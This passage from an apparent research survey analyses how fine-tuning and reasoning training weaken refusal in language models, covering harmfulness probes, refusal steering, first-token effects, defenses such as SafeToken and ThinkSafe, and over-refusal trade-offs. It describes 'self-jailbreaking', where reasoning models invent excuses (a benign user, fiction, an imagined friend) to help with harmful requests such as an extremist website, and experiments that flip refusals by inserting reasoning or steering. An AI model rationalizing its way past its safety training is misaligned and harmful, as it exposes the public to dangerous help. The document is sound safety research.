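XSTest most directly tests whether the signal depends on vocabulary, because it pairs prompts such as "how to kill a Python process" with ones such as "how to kill a person." The signal at the end of the request remained almost entirely intact on XSTest. Matching harmful and harmless requests for word count made no difference to the signal.

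Refitting the probe recovered roughly half of the lost separation, so some of the information at the end of the template had changed position rather than vanished. The probe for request length, a property unrelated to harm, also got worse. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs this token in general, as expected, since every fine-tune trains the model on answers, which begin there. But the harmfulness probe lost more than the length probe where refusal had weakened and less where it had held, so general disturbance doesn't explain the pattern.

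The evidence for recognition is weakest on requests from unseen sources. In the original models, the probe at the end of the request reached an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.96 on them, so part of its near-perfect score on familiar requests came from their sources. With the original threshold, it flagged 27 to 51 percent of the unseen harmful requests. By that standard, the original chat models would fail to recognize about half or more of them even before fine-tuning. Retention of 0.84 also means that fine-tuning weakened the signal somewhat on these requests, though AUROC fell by no more than 0.07.

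The unseen requests also help to interpret the drop at the end of the template. In the original models, the probe there flagged 97 to 99 percent of the harmful requests, but it also flagged 47 to 83 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but written to sound harmful and which chat models tend to refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Although Cao and colleagues trained both probes on the same labels, the one at the end of the template therefore behaves more like a measure of the model's inclination to refuse than of its judgment of harm. A drop in that measure needn't mean that the model has stopped recognizing harm.

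### Models that reason

Almost all of these versions answer without reasoning first. Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off and trained on ordinary answers, so the 138 versions don't show what reasoning training does. Reasoning training can also weaken refusal. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites two studies in which distilled reasoning models, which are trained on reasoning traces from a stronger model, refused harmful requests less often than their base counterparts.

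Tsatsos tested whether a harmfulness probe survives distillation. He fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from those base models using about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 in the base models, and distillation changed it by −0.011 to +0.010. The best classifier given only the text of the prompts reached 0.728, so the probes relied on more than the wording.

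Distillation turned the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. If the loss depended only on this rotation, a transferred probe would keep 82 percent of the separation at 35 degrees, the cosine of that angle. The transferred probes kept 88 to 98 percent of what a probe fitted on the distilled model achieved. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own weights, so part of the rotation probably happened in directions that don't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties turned by similar amounts, which suggests that the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

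On OR-Bench, the transferred probes had a smaller advantage over the text classifier, and for the Llama model it nearly disappeared. They also flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the signal that survives distillation partly reflects how dangerous a request sounds. Tsatsos did not measure refusals, and he started from base models, which had not yet had chat training. His result therefore concerns a distinction learned in pretraining and does not show whether a safety-trained chat model would lose the one it has.

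In an appendix, Cao and colleagues also tested one of the four distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They gave it the same LoRA training, with three seeds for each of five datasets, and applied probes frozen on the reasoning model itself. At the end of the request, retention was 1.01 to 1.04 in all 15 versions. At the end of the template, it was 0.60 to 0.70 after the three instruction datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), 0.80 to 0.89 after GSM8K, and 0.97 to 1.03 after MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

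These readings resemble those from the chat models, but they can't be linked to a change in refusal. Before the extra training, the model finished its reasoning on 249 of 288 harmful requests, and its final answers complied with 44 percent of them. After training on the instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning. Eight of the nine versions each produced a finished reasoning block in at most 17 of 676 answers, and the ninth did so in at most 50. The language models that judged compliance were reading the answer at the end of a reasoning trace before the training and a direct answer after it. Any difference in compliance would combine a change in refusal with the loss of reasoning, so Cao and colleagues left this model out of their main count.

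The distilled model was also an unusual starting point. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no safety-specific training is documented for DeepSeek's distilled models, and this one already complied with 44 percent of harmful requests, so there was less refusal for further training to weaken. That may be one reason the drop at the end of the template was smaller than in the Llama chat model, where retention fell to between 0.27 and 0.34 after LoRA training on the same instruction datasets. Another possible reason is that the distilled model originally began a reasoning trace at that token, not an answer, so its hidden state there may have held less information about refusing.

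Another test compares a model with reasoning on and off, without changing its weights. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) fits a harmfulness direction at every layer and measures how far the last input token's hidden state extends along it. For harmful prompts, this projection tends to rise steadily from layer to layer, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. The paper's detector classifies a prompt by the shape of that curve. In Qwen3-8B, the detector's average F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, was 83.4 with reasoning on and 84.7 with it off.

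The small difference between the modes offers limited reassurance because both use the same weights. If the input is identical up to the end of the request, the hidden states there are identical too, and only the formatting that follows can make a difference. Mohammad and Bayazıt also fitted new directions for the reasoning mode, which shows that the information was available but not that it stayed in the same place. In two chat models, they found that removing the harmfulness direction at one middle layer cut refusals of jailbreak prompts from about 94 to 60 percent, but they report no such intervention with reasoning switched on.

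Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation of why training on harmless data weakens refusal. When the probe is read at the end of the request, the compliance of the 84 weakened versions looks like action failure, at least on the kinds of request for which the probe is reliable. The evidence for reasoning models is thinner but points the same way. Yong and Bach found that these models still classify harmful requests correctly when asked. However, neither Cao and colleagues nor Tsatsos fitted a probe to a safety-trained chat model and then applied it unchanged after reasoning training. Reasoning training on such a chat model produced s1.1-7B, the model that helped with the extremist website.

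Even that experiment would cover only the start of reasoning. The trace can't alter the hidden states of the request, so a probe on those states would give the same reading whether the trace led to a refusal or to a step-by-step guide. Only probes on the trace's tokens can show whether the harmfulness signal is still present as the model reasons.

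## What is decided when reasoning starts, and what later reasoning changes

The hidden state at the first token of a reasoning trace predicts fairly well whether the model will refuse, even though that token is usually a word like "Okay", whatever the request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found this in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

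### What the first token predicts

Ri and colleagues chose prompts that are hard for models. The 2,500 harmful ones came from WildJailbreak, whose prompts use jailbreak wording, and FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national-security and public-safety risks. The 6,750 harmless ones came from five benchmarks that test for over-refusal, mostly with prompts that sound harmful. Each model answered each prompt once, and four classifiers voted on whether the final answer was a refusal. Ri and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the result of this vote from the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the trace.

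On held-out prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 and its balanced accuracy was 76 to 88 percent. When harmful and harmless prompts were mixed, the AUROC rose slightly to 0.90 to 0.97, probably because the probe could then benefit from telling the two kinds apart. A control probe given only the text of the first token performed at about chance in three of the models and reached an AUROC of 0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B. The useful information is therefore almost entirely in the hidden state, which draws on the whole request.

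This is a refusal probe because its labels record what the model did, so its success doesn't show that the model had recognized any harm. The probe could reach a high AUROC by detecting harmfulness if, among harmful prompts, the model refuses the ones it represents as most harmful. It could also do so by detecting topics and formats that the model tends to refuse regardless of how harmful it represents them to be.

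Ri and colleagues also fitted probes at 20 equally spaced positions in the prompt, excluding the template tokens. Prediction was weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end, where the model can first access the whole request. In the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the harmfulness signal was at the end of the request, and refusal formed in the template tokens after it. If reasoning models work the same way, the late improvement may come largely from the harmfulness signal.

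*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical language models, puts their internal states into words and tracks safety concern and refusal separately. Among 14 unsafe clinical requests that the model refused, a safety concern appeared in 11 while the model was reading the request, compared with none of 20 harmless requests. An explicit refusal appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 during generation. In six other unsafe requests, the same concerns appeared, but no refusal formed and the model complied. Those six look like action failures, although the number is small and the result depends on how accurately the words describe the internal states.

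Refusals and compliances are not equally easy to tell apart throughout the trace. Ri and colleagues measured the separation at 100 points, spaced by the fraction of the trace completed, with a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio:

J(t) = |mean state for refusals − mean state for compliances|² / V(t)

V(t) is the variance within the two groups, summed over all the numbers in the hidden state. If the means are 2 apart and V is 8, J is 4/8 = 0.5. If V rises to 40 while the means stay 2 apart, J falls to 4/40 = 0.1.

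In nine models, including two 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had distilled, Ri and colleagues found that J was high at the first token, low through the middle of the trace and high again at the end. The dip may reflect more varied text rather than indecision. Nearly every trace starts with the same word, so the hidden states at that point differ mostly because of the request. Halfway through, one trace may be naming a chemical while another is quoting a law, and this variety increases V even if the difference between refusals and compliances stays the same. A probe could ignore much of this variation, but J includes all of it.

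The recovery at the end is also compatible with the late drop in the refusal signal that Yin and colleagues report, because J measures the distance between the two groups, not how strongly either tends towards refusal.

Reasoning models also make early decisions on matters other than safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model's hidden states, before it had generated anything, to predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering the hidden states along the direction associated with this decision changed the choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

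### A drop in refusal at the first token

A model's hidden state can accurately predict whether the model will refuse, even when the state leans only weakly towards refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the hidden state leans towards refusal in three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama-8B) and the Qwen-based R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-14B. They compared each with a chat model from the same family.

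The comparison needs a refusal direction that both models share. Yang and colleagues found the attention heads most responsible for refusal in the chat model, ablated them, and recorded how the hidden states changed at each layer. They used the opposite of that change as the layer's refusal vector. At each token, they multiplied the hidden state by the refusal vector at every layer and averaged the results to get a refusal projection, S. Steering along these vectors also affected compliance in the reasoning models. In R1-Llama-8B, harmful compliance on JailbreakBench fell from 45 to 21 percent when they steered towards refusal and rose to 75 percent when they steered away from it.

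While the models read harmful prompts, the projections of the chat and reasoning models stayed fairly close. At the first generated token, the chat model's projection remained high and the reasoning model's fell sharply. Yang and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse and measure it by how much the gap between the two models widens:

onset change = (gap at the first generated token − gap at the last prompt token) / average size of the four projections

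Suppose the chat model has a projection of 4 at both tokens, while the reasoning model goes from 3 to 1. The gap widens by 2, from 1 to 3, and the average size of the four projections is 3, so the onset change is 2/3, or 67 percent. The onset change can be at most 400 percent. The table shows the results for 100 harmful prompts per pair, and harmful compliance on StrongREJECT for the two models where Yang and colleagues intervened.

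| Reasoning model | Chat model | Onset change (95% interval) | Harmful compliance, untreated | First token forced to be "Safety" | Refusal direction added at first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 189% (180–200) | 37.4% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% (15–25) | 49.2% | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 100% (91–109) | – | – | – |

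Changing one token, or one hidden state per layer, prevented most of the harmful answers. Longer openings were no more reliable. The eight-token sentence "Let's think about safety first." left harmful compliance at 10.5 percent in R1-Llama-8B and 24.6 percent in R1-Qwen-7B, both higher than with the single word.

The interventions show that the state at the first token affects the outcome. They are weaker evidence that the drop in the refusal projection causes the failures. R1-Qwen-7B had a much smaller drop than the other treated model, yet it complied more often before treatment, and adding the refusal direction reduced its harmful compliance by slightly more percentage points. A push towards refusal may help whether or not the projection has dropped. The comparison also lacks a neutral opening word, which would show how much of the effect comes from replacing "Okay" alone.

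On harmless prompts, R1-Llama-8B's projection also fell noticeably around the first generated token, while R1-Qwen-7B's stayed comparatively steady. Some of R1-Llama-8B's drop on harmful prompts therefore probably comes from starting a reasoning trace, when the model doesn't yet have to commit to an answer.

Another reason the chat models are imperfect comparisons is that DeepSeek did not start from them. It trained R1-Llama-8B from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which is also the base of the chat model. R1-Qwen-7B is an even looser match because it comes from a mathematical version of Qwen2.5. Its 20 percent could reflect a smaller drop or refusal vectors that fit it less well. For both models, the gap does not measure what reasoning training removed from a safety-trained model.

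Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to trace the affirmative opening through the model's layers. In the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 55 percent and "Alright" 45 percent. In the deep layers, words like these became the most likely whether the model eventually refused or produced harmful instructions, while words that begin a refusal became less likely.

They also estimated which words in a request favored an affirmative opening over "Sorry". In the reasoning models, the most influential structural element, such as "Write" or a line break, had 3.3 times as much influence as the most influential harmful word in requests the model eventually refused, and 3.5 times as much in requests it helped with. These similar ratios suggest that the opening is mostly a habitual response to the request's format.

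This habit helps explain how a model can have a low refusal projection and a highly predictive first token. Suppose the chat model's projection averages 4 on harmful requests, while the reasoning model's averages 1.1 on the requests it will refuse and 0.9 on those it will help with, with a typical spread of 0.05 in each group. Both of the reasoning model's averages are far below 4, but they differ by four times the spread, so a probe would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Ri and colleagues' probe can also use directions other than the refusal vector. R1-Llama-8B has both properties. It showed the largest onset change in Yang and colleagues' tests, and its J at the first token was high in Ri and colleagues' measurements.

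To counteract the drop, Yang and colleagues designed SafeToken, an artificial token whose embedding they trained on 1,000 examples without changing the model's weights. Placed at the end of the prompt, it reduced harmful compliance on StrongREJECT from 37 to 2 percent in R1-Llama-8B and from 49 to 5 percent in R1-Qwen-7B. A token trained the same way but placed at the beginning of the prompt did not reduce compliance, with rates of 42 and 65 percent. SafeToken also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 5 to 12 percent in R1-Llama-8B and from 13 to 37 percent in R1-Qwen-7B.

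### How often later reasoning changes the outcome

A predictive first token would matter less if models often changed course afterwards. To test this, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one off after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

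This value is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. If nine in ten refuse, it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Flipping a fair coin for each of the eight answers would give 0.875 on average, rather than 1, because small samples often split unevenly. The models' values were below 0.2 with only a fifth of the trace fixed, and they fell further as more of it was fixed. A value of 0.2 could mean about 95 percent agreement on every shortened trace, or complete agreement on most and wide disagreement on a few.

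The result has limits. The shortest excerpt was already a fifth of the trace, so it may have contained the sentences that settled the outcome. Low variance also means only that answers sampled from the same excerpt agree with one another, and they could still differ from the answer the model would have given after finishing its reasoning.

Another experiment by Ri and colleagues suggests that this sometimes happens. They cut reasoning traces short and forced the models to answer. Letting the models think longer tended to raise compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where it tended to raise refusal. Making them continue past their normal stopping point changed little.

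Turning reasoning off gives a similar result. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority of each set refused. The majority decision was the same with and without reasoning for 70 to 97 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where it changed, reasoning made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Reasoning therefore changes some outcomes, but on these prompts it mostly changes how readily a model refuses overall.

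The traces can look much more deliberative than this, with a model raising an objection, deciding the request is acceptable, and then raising the objection again. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label every sentence in traces from 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces contained at least one change of stance. For each change, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from the trace cut off before the change and 100 from the trace cut off after it.

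Between 71 and 92 percent of the changes of stance had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. Most came too late to matter, because 73 to 77 percent occurred when at least 95 percent of the sampled answers already had the same outcome. When a change did have a significant effect, 87 to 98 percent of the time it moved the answers in the direction its wording implied.

Some of the changes that appeared to have no effect may have had small effects that the test missed. With 100 answers on each side, an increase in refusals from 50 to 60 percent would not be statistically significant. The stance labels are also uncertain, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64 percent of sentences. Neither problem undermines the result for outcomes that were already almost unanimous, because that result depends little on fine differences between sentences.

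*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found that reasoning models rarely explore an unsafe line of thought and then recover. The trace either stays safe throughout, which the paper compares to a rubber stamp, or becomes harmful, in which case the answer tends to become more harmful too. This fits the finding in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* that a short reminder to think safely is needed only in the first few steps of reasoning.

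### Prompts where the trace decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They started with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, then added 500 more borderline ones because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the original prompts. A model wrote five reasoning traces for each prompt and five final answers for each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

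If the prompt alone determined the outcome, all 25 answers would vary no more than five answers from a single trace do. If the trace determined it, answers would vary between traces but hardly at all within one. At the extreme, one trace would produce only scores of 0 and another only scores of 1, so the standard deviation would be 0.5 over all the answers and 0 within each trace. The table shows the averages over all prompts.

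| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation by about half in the two DeepSeek models, by 38 percent in Qwen3-8B and by 93 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. Part of this reduction comes from sample size, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25 even if the trace makes no difference. For a prompt that a model refuses nine times in ten, the smaller sample alone would lower the expected standard deviation by about a third.

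In the clearest cases, though, the trace, rather than sampling, must have determined the outcome. On some prompts, every trace led to five nearly identical answers, but different traces led to opposite outcomes. If a model refused such a prompt half the time regardless of its trace, five sets of five answers would each be all refusals or all non-refusals only about once in a million attempts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 32 of these prompts for R1-Llama-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace off after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times. The outcomes stopped varying early in R1-Llama-8B's traces, often after the first sentence, but converged gradually in GPT-OSS-20B's.

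In R1-Llama-8B, opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request about identity theft, two openings that differed by a few words led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 completions each. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the same two openings to R1-Qwen-7B, the scores were 1.00 and 0.13. Both models were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the same associations between opening phrases and outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn the form of deliberation without its full function.

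OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B differently, using reinforcement learning and teaching it to reason about safety policies in its trace. The model is also larger, and Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson shows that altering GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning trace can make it refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. When he inserted an analysis that presented a harmless request as harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. When he inserted an analysis that excused a harmful request, the model complied with six of ten requests it had previously refused every time, and with five of the same ten in a repeat test.

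The samples are small, and an analysis that a researcher inserts may be more one-sided than anything the model would write itself. The experiment shows that a decision to refuse can still be reversed after reasoning starts, but it doesn't measure how often the model's own reasoning reverses it. The model's refusal projection also moved towards compliance when the inserted excuse was stronger, but projections onto about one in five comparable random directions moved just as far, so this shift is poor evidence of what changed inside the model.

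In R1-Llama-8B, the hidden states and the written trace both seem to sustain refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering reversed 39 percent of the refusals when the original trace was kept and 94 percent when the model wrote a new trace under steering. The new traces still led to compliance in 48 percent of cases after steering stopped. The original trace therefore protected some of the refusals, and a changed trace could produce much of the effect of steering on its own.

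These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over large sets in which most outcomes were fairly predictable from the prompt, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts where the outcome depended on the trace. On those prompts, GPT-OSS-20B can settle on an outcome gradually, even though its outcomes hardly vary on most others (its average standard deviation is 0.045).

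The first-token probe could not have detected the trace's influence on such prompts. If two traces for the same prompt both begin with "Okay", the model has processed the same text up to that token, so its hidden states there are identical and the probe gives both traces the same score, even if their outcomes differ. Ri and colleagues also fit and tested the probe on only one trace per prompt, so its AUROC measures how well it distinguishes between prompts.

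The harmfulness signal at the end of the request can't explain these differences either, because it doesn't depend on the trace. Either the traces change how the model later represents the request, or they change whether the model acts on the same representation.

### What a successful defense proves

If the first few sentences usually decide the outcome, adding safety reasoning might do little more than make the model more likely to refuse. Ri and colleagues tested this with nine published defenses on their four models. Three act only while the model generates text: one opens the trace with the sentence about thinking of safety first, one periodically checks the trace for harm, and one inserts the reminders that Kim and colleagues designed. The other six retrain the model. One of these, In and colleagues' R1-ACT, adds a harm assessment to the trace.

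None of the 36 combinations of model and defense reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Most reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal, and some did the reverse or made both worse. The table gives percentages for seven settings on two of the models.

| Defense | Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful compliance | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal |
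|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 6.0 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| Opening sentence about safety | 68.2 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| Reminders during the trace | 80.8 | 11.0 | 21.3 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 | 37.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 67.5 |

STAR-1 trains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. It made Qwen3-8B much more likely to refuse and GPT-OSS-20B much less likely to. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe traces, and RAPO rewards safety reasoning proportionate to the prompt's risk.

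In tests by Ri and colleagues, ThinkSafe produced the largest fall in harmful compliance on Qwen3-8B, from 86.9 to 30.9 percent, but over-refusal rose from 6.0 to 44.6 percent. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a better balance, but it measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are easier than the ones Ri and colleagues used. Without any defense, Qwen3-8B refused only 1.1 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 6.4 percent in OR-Bench-Hard and 7.9 percent in FalseReject, so XSTest may miss much of the over-refusal that ThinkSafe causes.

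A defense can raise over-refusal and still make a model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Qwen3-8B's original rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal would then put the two means only 0.43 standard deviations apart. If ThinkSafe had only lowered the threshold, cutting harmful compliance to 30.9 percent would have raised over-refusal to about 53 percent. Over-refusal was actually 44.6 percent, which corresponds to a separation of 0.63. RAPO's results correspond to 0.78. On these assumptions, both methods made the model slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompts, although much of ThinkSafe's gain in safety came from refusing more of both.

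The defenses also did little to make the traces more deliberative. The three that act during generation mostly reduced the number of stance changes, including those that had affected the answer. Training on the model's own traces, as ThinkSafe does, left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before and made meaningful stance changes rarer. Training on traces from other sources made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering AUROC by 0.11, but didn't make meaningful changes more common.

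A successful repair doesn't prove that the model had recognized the harm all along, because training a model to refuse more in general also lowers harmful compliance. If a model helps with 100 harmful requests, half of them recognition failures and half action failures, training it to refuse anything on a sensitive topic could turn 80 of them into refusals. At least 30 of those would be recognition failures, even though the model's recognition hadn't improved. The training would also make the model refuse harmless questions on the same topics, which is the pattern in Ri and colleagues' results.

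The same objection applies to SafeToken, Yang and colleagues' repair. It worked less well against jailbreaks. In R1-Llama-8B, harmful compliance fell from 51 to 23 percent on WildJailbreak, but from 37 to 2 percent on StrongREJECT. Yang and colleagues suggest that SafeToken helps when the model recognizes harm but fails to refuse, and that jailbreaks can prevent the model from recognizing harm at all. This is plausible, but they did not measure the harmfulness signal in either set of requests. Testing it would require measuring that signal in each request before adding SafeToken, then checking whether the new refusals came mostly from requests where the signal had been strong.

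## How reasoning can lower the model's estimate of harm

Yong and Bach define self-jailbreaking as a model using its reasoning to get around its own safety training when the request contains no jailbreak or deception. In the extremist-website trace, for example, the model justifies a harmful request and then helps. Self-jailbreaking appears after training on mathematics, science or code unrelated to harm.

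The model may excuse a request by assuming that the user is a security professional, that the request is hypothetical or for a story, or that the user lives in a country where the act is legal. It may also reason that answering would do some good. When asked for content that would incite hatred of a religion, s1.1-7B invented a friend who wanted such content and reasoned that knowing what might work would help it steer the friend away.

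### How much of the failure it explains

Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on StrongREJECT and limited each trace to 500 tokens. GPT-5 rated every final answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and any rating above 1 counted as harmful compliance. This threshold is low, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail gets a 2. GPT-5 also labelled the sentences in which a model made excuses. To check the labels, Yong and Bach hand-annotated 250 traces containing nearly 8,300 sentences. GPT-5 flagged 93 percent of the traces that contained an excuse, and 94 percent of the traces it flagged contained one.

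The reasoning models complied with most of the prompts. Depending on the model, 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers came after reasoning that included excuses for complying. For the rest, the written reasoning contained no such excuse.

Mao and colleagues also use the name self-jailbreak and attribute far more failures to it, up to 93.7 percent of unsafe answers in DeepSeek-R1. But they count every trace that identifies the risk before an unsafe answer, including those that only add a warning. DeepSeek-R1 recast the request as benign in 41 percent of these cases, or about 38 percent of all its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. Mao and colleagues also used different prompts from Yong and Bach's, taken from WildJailbreak, where the request itself may suggest an innocent purpose.

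The models don't seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched the problems used to train s1.1-7B for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none.

Two results suggest that the models still recognized the harm. In more than 85 percent of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 percent of the time.

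Both results are weaker than they look. GPT-5 labelled cases using a definition of self-jailbreaking in which the model clearly understands that the request is harmful and rationalizes helping anyway. The high rate of acknowledged harm among those cases is therefore partly a result of the definition. The classification test contained only harmful prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 percent. The test also measured what the models concluded when asked, not what they represented while rationalizing.

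### A harmfulness signal inside the trace

To follow the signal through the trace, Yong and Bach computed two directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that became s1.1-7B. They used 100 questions from XSTest and pairs of opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model. For one direction, they asked the model to classify each question as safe or unsafe, while the system prompt told it to treat every request as harmful or every request as benign. For the other, the system prompt told it to help with everything or with nothing. They kept the responses that followed the instruction, averaged the hidden states over each response, and subtracted:

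perceived-harmfulness direction = mean("unsafe" verdicts) − mean("safe" verdicts)

compliance direction = mean(instructed help) − mean(instructed refusals)

The directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, consistent with the separation of harmfulness and refusal in chat models. When the model was asked to classify a harmful request, steering against compliance made it decline to answer, while steering against perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe.

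However, Yong and Bach derive the perceived-harmfulness direction using system prompts that dictate the verdict whatever the question, whereas Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. The perceived-harmfulness direction may therefore partly represent an intention to write "unsafe" rather than an assessment of the request. Yong and Bach took the directions from the chat model because it follows system prompts better, but reasoning training may have shifted the corresponding directions in s1.1-7B.

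At the last token of each sentence, they computed a score for every layer:

score at layer l = (hₗ · vₗ) / |V|

Here hₗ is the hidden state, vₗ is the direction at that layer, and V joins the directions from all layers into one long vector. Suppose there are two layers, with v₁ = (3, 0) and v₂ = (0, 4), so |V| is 5. If the hidden states before a sentence are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the scores are 6/5 = 1.2 and 12/5 = 2.4. If the states after it are (1, 1) and (1, 2), the scores are 0.6 and 1.6. The changes are −0.6 and −0.8, and their average, −0.7, is the sentence's effect.

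Yong and Bach plot these changes for one request, the one for an extremist website. Perceived harmfulness falls and compliance rises at several of the model's excuses. These include the seventh sentence, which proposes the mock site, and the twenty-third, which says such a site should exist only for education, satire or parody.

The 2026 conference version of the paper describes this plot confusingly. It treats negative scores as recognition of harm and describes the falling scores as "becoming less negative", which would be a rise. The paper's tables and steering experiments use the opposite convention, which is the only one that fits how the direction was built. Under that convention, a lower score means the model treats the request as less harmful.

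The score's level is harder to interpret than its changes. Before the trace begins, StrongREJECT prompts score below zero with a direction computed from response tokens, as if the model considered them safe, but far above zero with one computed from prompt tokens. Both scores fall at the seventh and twenty-third sentences. This is fairly good evidence that the score drops, but it doesn't show whether the request still scores higher than a harmless one afterward. A drop alone doesn't show that the model has stopped recognizing harm, because a high score can fall and still mark the request as harmful.

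### Replacing the excuse

A single trajectory could be unusual, so Yong and Bach also measured 102 cases they had annotated by hand. Whenever s1.1-7B produced an excuse, they paused it and regenerated the sentence until GPT-5 no longer labelled it an excuse. They then compared the effects of the original sentence and its replacement. Everything before the two sentences was identical, so the difference must come from the sentences.

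| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse, average | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated sentence without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Excuse: benign user | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Excuse: hypothetical situation | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Excuse: some good may come of it | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Excuse: educational purpose | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Excuse: fiction | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Excuse: legal exception | +2.6 | −1.9 |

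Perceived harmfulness fell most when the model supposed that the user was benign and least when it supposed that a legal exception applied. This is expected if the score tracks an assessment of the request, since a legal act can still hurt people.

The score may also reflect the words used in the excuse. The excuse's last token often follows words such as "story" or "educational", and the hidden state at that token represents those words as well as the request. A useful control would be a sentence that uses the same innocent words but makes no excuse, such as one noting that the user has *not* mentioned a story. If the score fell just as far after that sentence, the drop would be due to the vocabulary.

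To test the effect on behavior, Yong and Bach let the model write its excuse and then added the perceived-harmfulness direction at every layer as it continued. Without steering, about 90 percent of the answers got a harmfulness rating of 3, meaning a usable outline with some specific details. Stronger steering produced more refusals. In the website example, the model originally assumed that the user was curious. With steering, it reasoned that the user might be planning something illegal, and it refused.

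This shows that the model can still refuse after an excuse. It is weaker evidence that the excuse worked by lowering perceived harmfulness, because steering against the compliance direction after the excuse also increased refusals. The experiment also included no harmless requests, so the same steering might have made the model refuse those too.

### Losing, revising or justifying

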